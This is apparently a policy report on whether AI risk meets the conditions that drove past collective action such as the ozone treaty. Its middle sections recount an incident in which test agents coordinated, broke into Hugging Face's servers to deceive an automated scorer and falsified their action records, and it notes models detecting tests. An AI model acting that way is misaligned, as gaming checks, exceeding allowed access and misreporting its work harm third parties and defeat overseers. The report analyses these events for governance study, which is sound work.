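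Institutions and cross-border harm are useful additions where countries have to act together, but they matter less where one country or firm can protect itself. Most Y2K repairs and the asteroid search went ahead without a treaty because those who paid had enough reason of their own to act.

Political alignment is harder to use as an explanation, because the reasoning is circular if the only evidence that governments were aligned is that they reached an agreement. But observers can judge beforehand whether countries are rivals and whether a remedy would change the balance of power between them. Rivalry helps explain why COVID-19 led to such a weak treaty even though the WHO already existed and the virus spread worldwide.

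### Can an effort create its own conditions?

The ozone treaty helped to create the substitutes that made it affordable. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Eugenie Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 likely replacements for CFCs, and compared the counts with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The treaty appeared to increase patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. Under a second method, which gave most weight to the comparison chemicals whose trends before the treaty best matched those of the replacements, the estimated increases were about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

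Dugoua doubts that companies had already developed substitutes in secret. If they had, they would have rushed to patent the substitutes as soon as the treaty made them valuable, but patents rose gradually.

The treaty may not have caused all of the rise in patents. The rise became statistically significant only in 1989, after scientists had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole and DuPont had announced that it would stop making them. But both events made stricter rules more likely, so they too gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes.

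Dugoua describes the ozone agreements as a series of steps in which a modest but binding cut forced firms to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut. The first cut was possible because companies could substantially reduce their need for new CFCs at low cost by recycling them and using them more carefully. Action against a catastrophe can therefore strengthen a condition that is already partly met, but the ozone case doesn't show that it can create one that is absent.

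Effort has improved other conditions too. NASA's DART mission made asteroid deflection partly verifiable, and the American inspection body founded after Three Mile Island became the model for an international body founded after Chernobyl.

### Earlier attempts to draw lessons for AI

Writers on AI have often used these precedents. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the CFC phase-out in support of an international body to govern advanced AI, but does not examine whether countries would accept one. This omission weakens the comparison, because CFC makers could switch to selling other products. Grey and Segerie use the ozone precedent more carefully. They attribute the treaty's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for poorer countries, and warn that AI moves faster than climate change and brings more immediate competition. *Advancing a Global Framework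 for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends shared standards and continuous oversight, as in aviation and shipping.

Critics object that such analogies mislead, especially comparisons with nuclear weapons. They point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop quickly and inspectors would struggle to detect. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because a difference may show why an old policy would fail.

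The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows that even a very vivid signal can fail to bring agreement when the remedy seems to leave a rival permanently behind. The United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The destruction of Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, yet the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

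AI can be judged against the four conditions even if it doesn't resemble CFCs or asteroids, but doing so assumes that governments and firms will respond to costs, pressure and evidence much as they did before. That assumption could fail if, for example, AI itself made inspections much cheaper or changed how governments reach decisions.

### How much weight each condition deserves

A cheap substitute deserves the most weight. Every strong response had one, the climate negotiations did not, and its availability often determines whether powerful companies champion action or oppose it. Where no substitute is cheap enough for countries to act alone, verification becomes nearly as important.

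Every success had a champion, but it is hard to tell how much difference champions made, because a clear danger and an affordable remedy tend to attract them. The vivid signal is the weakest predictor of success. It can speed up action when a remedy is ready, as it did after Chernobyl, but the spray-can ban came without a vivid signal and the Baruch Plan failed despite having one.

This ranking is tentative. Four conditions with three scores each can combine in 81 ways, and the two tables contain only nine columns and rows, some covering the same danger. The cases are also famous, and anyone scoring them already knows how they turned out. A sample this small can refute a sweeping claim, such as that a large enough shock will always produce a treaty, but it cannot show how likely governments are to act on a new danger.

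## Has AI produced a signal vivid enough to prompt action?

The strongest candidate for a vivid signal is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Most Americans polled that autumn were worried about AI, but many had been worried before the incident. The incident is also open to very different interpretations.

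### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent carries out a task by taking one action after another on a computer, with little or no human help. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack into practice targets. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, was not one of the targets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July one of them set up a message board on a shared system. By 13 July about 1,200 agents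 had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out the answers they needed. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and others began searching the company's systems for clues about the scorer. They broke into its servers on 11 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which faded on 12 July after many of their runs ended. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the answers they already had would have passed.

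The harm Wijk and colleagues describe is unauthorised access to computers. The agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, used a cloud computer that someone else had rented, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. The investigators did not assess the extent of the damage. They identified several immediate causes, including the impossible tasks, the shared system and an unusually persistent OpenAI model, but did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

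OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators say they noted any other information important to their conclusions that OpenAI withheld. They spent six days at the company and could not run the main model involved. The records were enormous, with a small part missing, and the investigators relied on AI tools that often made mistakes to analyse them. They accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which was worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that in some decisions about wording and redactions they considered the risk that other companies would stop inviting outsiders to investigate, but they stand by their findings.

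### A preview of losing control, or a contained failure?

OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot. It was one only if similar behaviour could do far more harm elsewhere, and whether it could is the main point in dispute.

Several features of the attack support the view that it was a preview of losing control of AI. The agents divided up the work, and some gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to get information for the others. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. At least 96 agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing they did required hostility towards people or a desire for power. This fits the concern about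 misalignment, which is that a capable system may pursue even an ordinary goal by means its developers never wanted.

One can argue that this was a contained security failure because the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given some of them tasks they could not complete and left them a way to communicate. Engineers can correct those mistakes. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched used the message board. The falsified records that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, though more elaborate ones would have been harder to detect. The reasoning the researchers read was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Hugging Face also shut the agents out.

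These interpretations differ mainly over what agents would do with a different goal or greater access. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has disclosed some evidence of a pattern, reporting that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. This makes it harder to dismiss the attack as a single accident, but it doesn't show that agents could resist a determined effort to shut them down. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can attack a real company for a trivial purpose, but much weaker evidence that they could escape human control permanently.

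### Comparison with the ozone hole and the comet

The table compares the attack with two earlier signals on four points.

| | Ozone hole | Comet striking Jupiter | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could observe | Severe thinning over Antarctica every spring | Plumes and scars visible through telescopes | Published extracts from records held by OpenAI |
| Cause | Disputed at first, then traced to CFCs | Known from the start | OpenAI's agents, though how training led to the behaviour is unclear |
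| Simple explanation | The planet's shield has a hole in it | A comet hit a planet | AI agents broke into a company while cheating on a test |
| Bearing on the larger danger | CFCs were destroying the layer that protects people | A similar object could hit Earth | Disputed |

The attack does well on the first three points. It happened to a named company on known dates, and outside investigators confirmed who was responsible. It is also easy to summarise, although it takes longer to explain why agents would break into a company to learn about a scorer.

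The July attack's bearing on the larger danger is harder to establish. Research flights over Antarctica answered the equivalent question for ozone, but nobody can take such measurements of an AI system that does not exist yet. Predicting a catastrophe from the attack requires further assumptions about how capable future agents will be, what goals they will have and how well people will control them.

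Popular culture has already given AI an image as familiar as the spaceship shields that helped people understand the ozone hole. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who mentioned *Terminator*'s killer robots and said people relate to them. But the July attack looked nothing like the film, and a comparison with science fiction can invite the same ridicule that held back the asteroid search. Theusch worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also felt he could do nothing to control AI, whereas Americans who worried about CFCs could stop buying spray cans.

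### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, so the 64 per cent cannot be read as a measure of fear of catastrophe.

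Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked adults more directly how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73 per cent were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent), while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac found similar views, with 47 per cent in favour of slowing down and 30 per cent wanting companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated.

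Some people are concerned about extinction because they think it is likely, and others because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, before the attack. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Even a large majority who say they are concerned may therefore put little pressure on politicians.

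### Did the attack change public opinion?

The best evidence of any change comes from asking the same question before and after July. In April 2023, the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question to 1,989 adults that November, the figure was 43 per cent. MarketingProfs reports that it was 36 per cent among 1,110 adults surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024.

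The table adds later YouGov figures by political outlook, as well as Quinnipiac's repeated questions about daily life and jobs.

| Opinion | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, all adults | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 36% in late 2024 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals | 42% in 2023, 61% in 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, conservatives | 45% in 2023, 44% in 2026 |
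| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% in April 2025, 70% in March 2026 |

The figures for liberals and conservatives come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals have become much more concerned since 2023, but the attack happened near the end of that three-year period. YouGov had already found Americans' concern about extinction rising during 2025, after the low point in late 2024. Company leaders were also calling for a slowdown in September 2026, so even a sudden rise that month would have had more than one possible cause.

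Quinnipiac's question about daily life allows a closer comparison. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen by 11 points in a year. The share did not rise further after the attack, and its change from 55 to 53 per cent is too small to mean much. But the question is about people's own lives, so someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer.

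The share of people who think AI is developing too fast did not clearly rise either. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71 per cent in May, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September. Different organisations ran the polls, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell. The evidence shows that the public was worried before July, but not how much the attack added to that worry.

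Concern about AI also hasn't grown equally among Democrats and Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious. If the attack had been an unmistakable sign of danger, it would probably have raised concern in both groups. Still, similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority, so a politician could appeal to both.

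### Extinction, misuse and jobs

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. The July attack on Hugging Face was an example of the latter, since no person directed the agents to carry it out. It is therefore little evidence of whether criminals or terrorists could use AI to cause mass harm.

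Concern about jobs had also grown before the attack. The share of respondents expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). This report's definition of catastrophic AI risk excludes unemployment, but unemployment could create public support for regulation, and some rules might address both problems. A general slowdown in AI development might protect jobs and give safety researchers more time, but a law requiring companies to retrain workers would do nothing to keep AI under control.

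In follow-up polling in April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

### People who think the alarm is exaggerated

A quarter of the adults in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no concern about AI threatening human survival. Some people doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to threaten it. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, reported by Android Central, 61 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving without ever surpassing human intelligence. But the July attack did not depend on its agents being more intelligent than people. Hundreds of agents worked at once and shared what each had learned.

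Others accept that AI is progressing rapidly but are not alarmed by it. Kelly Opp, a Republican from New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that technologies naturally advance quickly once they get going and that the speed did not bother her. She worried instead that people would overuse AI, become lazy and lose personal connections.

Alternatively, the public may have absorbed the industry's own claims about how powerful its products are. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented a September poll by the news organisation Politico as evidence that most Americans were "buying" AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. Repeated warnings from prominent people may well have increased concern. But Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so trust in them is unlikely to be the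 whole explanation. The attack also gives people something to judge besides the companies' predictions, although OpenAI controlled access to the evidence.

### Scoring the signal

As of December 2026, AI partly meets the condition of a vivid signal. In July, AI agents broke into a company without being instructed to, a concrete event that non-experts can understand. The case for concern no longer rests on theory alone. But the attack is a weaker signal than the comet impact, because people can accept every established fact about the attack and still disagree about whether it foreshadows a catastrophe.

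The score applies to the danger of losing control of AI. The attack is not a comparable signal of deliberate misuse, which more Americans fear than loss of control. The signal would be considerably stronger with evidence that agents would knowingly cause serious harm, or would resist shutdown outside a test. If developers corrected the faults in OpenAI's test and such behaviour stopped, the attack would look more like an ordinary security failure.

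## Is there a cheap substitute for more capable AI?

Refrigerator owners don't care whether the coolant is a CFC, so manufacturers could replace the dangerous ingredient and sell almost the same product. But buyers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, want the capability itself. For example, a company that pays for an AI agent to find flaws in its software is paying for the same skill and persistence that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

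A substitute would have to either match the useful capabilities of more capable AI without the dangerous behaviour, or satisfy customers with less capability. The main candidates are specialised systems, AI that predicts but does not act, models trained more safely, and today's models.

### Specialised systems

A specialised system can perform only one kind of task. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins but cannot send an email or break into a server. Biologists around the world use it, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

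Such systems are useful, but they can replace general AI only for some uses. Each one needs suitable data and its own developers, whereas the same general model can draft a contract and correct a computer program. Companies that sell general models, and customers who use those models for programming and office work, would lose most from a switch to specialised ones. Specialisation also does more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse. A system that designs medicines could help someone design a poison, even if it has no goals and takes no actions of its own.

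### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep the breadth of a general model but remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI". In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero's approach is based on the idea that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another.

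Today's leading models first learn to predict human text, and further training then rewards them for responses that people like. Bengio thinks the first stage teaches models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and the second can give them goals their developers never chose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both the data and the training.

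Software would first label the training text to separate claims from facts. "The Earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the Earth is flat". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. The system, called the Predictor, would then search for the explanation that best fits all the data, and so learn to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. To explain why someone wrote that the Earth is flat, it would have to estimate the probability that the Earth really is flat and consider other reasons for the claim. Users could then ask it what is true, not just what a person would say.

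Training would score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, not on what happens after people act on its answers, so it would have no incentive to give an answer that steers events. A separate program would use the Predictor as a guardrail. It would compare the estimated chance of harm with and without releasing an answer, and withhold the answer if releasing it raised that chance by more than a limit people had set.

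The paper proves an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ E × R

Here R is the largest share, before training, of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data about equally well. E is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and E were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that support one another, and they expect E to be small because training never rewards harm. These expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, and the proof is simple once a reader accepts those arguments. The paper also sets requirements for the labelling software but gives no finished method of meeting them.

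The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. The lack of a guarantee for agents is the most serious gap for a substitute, because the world is demanding agents, as Bengio acknowledged on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He proposes to build an agent by asking the Predictor which action would probably achieve the user's goal without causing harm. He says similar mathematics can make this agent safe, but the published proof does not cover it.

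If the design works as Bengio hopes, customers would lose very little. He expects it to be more capable than current models because it would reason about causes, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was sceptical because companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Only a large working model could show whether the design is as capable as he expects.

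An online critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that the method would fall short in practice and that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents. The second objection is strongest if people turn the Predictor into an agent.

LawZero does not yet have a large model to test. Bengio planned to train small models, which he said would not be competitive, and to retrain larger existing ones, which would mean giving up the mathematical guarantee. A full-scale model built from scratch would cost billions of dollars. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported 300 million Canadian dollars in new government funding, which LawZero (2026) describes as a commitment of "up to" that amount.

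Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. A guardrail filters the dangerous product but does not replace it. It might block harmful actions, with some delay and some mistaken refusals, but the underlying agents would still be there if it failed.

### Safer training

Developers could instead keep building agents but train them more carefully to be honest and to respect limits. Researchers call any resulting loss of performance or extra expense an "alignment tax". If the tax were small, safer agents would be the closest equivalent to a new coolant, because customers would still get nearly everything they wanted.

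AI companies already train their models to behave well, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong and carried it out anyway. Bengio calls the current approach a game of cat and mouse, in which companies patch each fault as it appears. He says the most advanced models can detect tests and behave better during them, so a patch may seem to work when it has not. Still, he accepts that nobody can be sure the current methods will fail.

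Wiblin argued that even imperfect methods could be extremely valuable. If they cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, removing the remaining 10 points would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio considers even a 1 per cent chance unacceptable and wants companies to pursue both approaches.

It is hard to measure how much usefulness a model loses through safety training. LawZero found that the benchmark scores of most openly available models fell after a little extra training of any kind, probably because developers had tuned the models to the tests. A lower score after safety training may therefore not mean the model has become less useful.

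Even a small loss of capability from safer training can matter when companies are closely matched. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If safer training lowered a model's score by 2 points, it would set the company back by about seven weeks. Most customers would barely notice, but the company might lose first place to a rival that skipped the training. If every company accepted the same delay, none would lose its position.

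### Keeping today's models

Another option is to stop making AI more capable and make better use of what exists. The falling price of existing capabilities limits what we would give up by doing this. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent every quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

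*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by between 5-fold and 10-fold a year.

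The saving in Tabarrok's example came from a new model, so a ban on training any new model would prevent much of the expected fall in prices. A limit on capability alone would let developers keep building cheaper models with the same abilities.

Either rule would give up whatever more capable AI could have achieved. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people with those diseases would lose most from a long halt. Customers also appear to consider older models a poor substitute for the newest ones, since they pay much more for the newest. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the newest models was rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even while older capabilities became cheaper.

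If only one company stopped improving its models, it would soon face cheap competition. Epoch AI found that the best free models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less.

Sticking with today's models would not remove the dangers they pose. Existing agents have attacked a company, and as prices fall, more people can use whatever harmful skills these models have. A limit on capability would only stop new abilities from adding to the danger, whereas replacing CFCs removed the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

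### What the companies have at stake

In 1987 DuPont sold roughly $600 million worth of CFCs, about 2 per cent of its total revenue. It could have given them up and remained one of the world's largest chemical companies. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from their models. A limit on new capabilities would not end those sales immediately, but it would stop the companies from offering anything much better than their cheaper rivals. Google is more like DuPont because it earns most of its revenue from advertising.

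The companies have also spent heavily because they expect more capable models to earn the money back. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends more in three days than Canada and Germany have promised LawZero in total.

### When is restraint worth its cost?

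Suppose restraint costs C and would lower the probability of a disaster that causes a loss of L. Restraint is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by more than C ÷ L. For example, spending $10 to protect a $1,000 bicycle makes sense if it reduces the chance of theft by more than one percentage point.

If each life is valued at $1 million, an AI disaster that killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, and extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. Neither total includes future generations. The value per life is below the usual American figure because most people live in poorer countries.

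The cost of restraint depends on how much good AI would do. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) cites a calculation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI could be worth thousands of trillions of dollars. If the benefits were worth $10,000 trillion today and people discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, a one-year delay would cost about $480 trillion. But extinction would destroy those benefits too, which raises the cost of extinction to $18,000 trillion.

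| Assumptions | Cost of restraint (C) | Loss (L) | Reduction in probability needed (C ÷ L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest cost, a tenth of people die | $1 trillion | $800 trillion | 0.125 percentage points |
| Higher cost, a tenth of people die | $10 trillion | $800 trillion | 1.25 points |
| Higher cost, extinction | $10 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 0.125 points |
| Year's delay of enormous benefits, extinction | $480 trillion | $18,000 trillion | about 2.7 points |

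The cost varies 480-fold in this table, but the reduction in the probability of disaster needed to justify it stays below 3 percentage points. Someone who thinks a slowdown would lower that probability by 5 points should accept all four bargains, and someone who thinks it would make no difference should reject them all. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far a slowdown would lower the probability.

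That reduction depends on both the size of the risk and the share of it that a slowdown would remove. In the second row, restraint has to lower the probability by 1.25 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent but expects a slowdown to remove only a hundredth of it gets a reduction of 0.1 points, and should oppose the slowdown. If they instead put the risk at 2 per cent and expected a slowdown to remove three-quarters of it, the reduction would be 1.5 points, and they should support it. Surveys that ask researchers for the probability of catastrophe leave out how much of it a slowdown would remove.

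For ozone, chemists could calculate roughly how much damage a given cut in CFCs would prevent, and the expected benefits were so large that a tenfold error would not have changed the decision. No comparable theory shows how much a year's delay in AI would reduce risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them, but that current models give researchers a great deal to study. His argument makes a benefit from delay plausible but does not quantify it.

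### Slowing down alone

A company that slows down alone bears the full loss but removes only part of the danger, because its rivals carry on. Fortune (2026) reports Bengio's view that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. Amodei's plan fits this view. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever other companies did, but he proposed limits on the pace of progress only as a joint agreement among companies, with government support.

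The equivalent argument about countries is that if the United States slowed down, China would catch up. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks AI, describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". The best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But the institute warns that developers can tailor models to do well in rankings, so the real gap may have been larger. It may also have widened since, because Amodei says AI began to advance much faster around the summer of 2026.

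A pause by one country is less useful if its lead is small. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and stops for a year. China catches up after six months and keeps going, so the pause delays the world's most capable AI by only six months. If Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, the pause could raise the probability of disaster, in which case it would not be justified even if it required no sacrifice.

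American companies have a stronger advantage in chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI notes that worldwide demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A chip shortage could stop Chinese companies from moving far ahead during an American slowdown. They might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. But they came close to matching American models despite the restrictions, so it would be risky to count on a shortage to hold them back for long.

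The argument about China is strongest if the main danger is that a rival government will control powerful AI. If the main danger is that nobody will be able to control it, the argument is weaker, because building such a system first does not protect a country from it. In that case, Americans and Chinese would both benefit from a slowdown, though each would still prefer the other to slow down first. Amodei takes both dangers seriously. He argues that coordinated pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, could preserve both the companies' commercial advantage and the American lead.

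### Would limits produce a substitute?

Supporters of restraint can reply that substitutes for CFCs also looked inadequate until the Montreal Protocol created a market for them, a case of technology forcing. AI companies have more money and talent than the chemical industry had, but Bengio says they have given other methods too little attention. A binding limit would give every company the same reason to explore them. Bengio's design would also reuse much of the existing technology, including the same kinds of neural network and most of the same data.

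But chemical companies knew that a replacement had to cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. Chemists could test for both, and DuPont already had promising compounds in its laboratories. Scientist AI is at an earlier stage, and nobody has built a large one. Safety is also harder to test in AI, because a system that passes may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

What a limit restricts would also determine what companies invent. The limit on CFCs gave companies a reason to develop chemicals that worked without harming ozone. A limit on the computing power used to train AI would give them a reason to get more capability out of the same power, and that added capability would bring the danger back. A rule against training agents through rewards for what they achieve in the world would be closer to the ozone treaty, because it would create demand for systems like the Predictor.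 That rule would help only if Bengio is right that such training is a main source of the danger.

The ozone treaty's approach of starting with cheap cuts is easier to copy. Governments could begin by requiring independent guardrails on the most capable agents, which would create a market for safer designs without banning anything.

### Scoring the substitute

As of December 2026, there is no cheap substitute for AI if the remedy is to stop making models more capable. Specialised systems and today's models cover many uses, but the largest expected benefits come from the general capabilities that people would have to give up.

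AI partly meets the condition if the remedy is a coordinated slowdown of a year or two. Most of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost, and companies could bear the cost if their rivals did too. AI does not meet the condition if one company or country acts alone. That would change if LawZero, or anyone else, demonstrated a safe agent that could do the work customers now pay to have frontier models do.

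## Who is pushing for action on AI, and what do they stand to gain or lose?

The most prominent people asking for limits on AI are the heads of the companies that build it. In September 2026, leading figures from four rival companies agreed publicly that the industry should pace development. They understand the technology and can change what their companies do. But those companies hope to earn enormous sums from it, and the US president opposes a slowdown. Scientists, campaigners and other politicians also want limits, though few have authority over the companies.

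### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

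OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, whose signers argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the earlier example of ten countries.

About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed the letter, according to an early count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Most employees had not signed, although many of the most senior had.

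Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was worthwhile because it attracted more signatures.

### Four leaders in nine hours

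On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses. Within an hour, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

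Amodei gave two reasons for changing pace: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the July attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He accepted that the attack did little economic damage, but feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

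He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as they can verify compliance.

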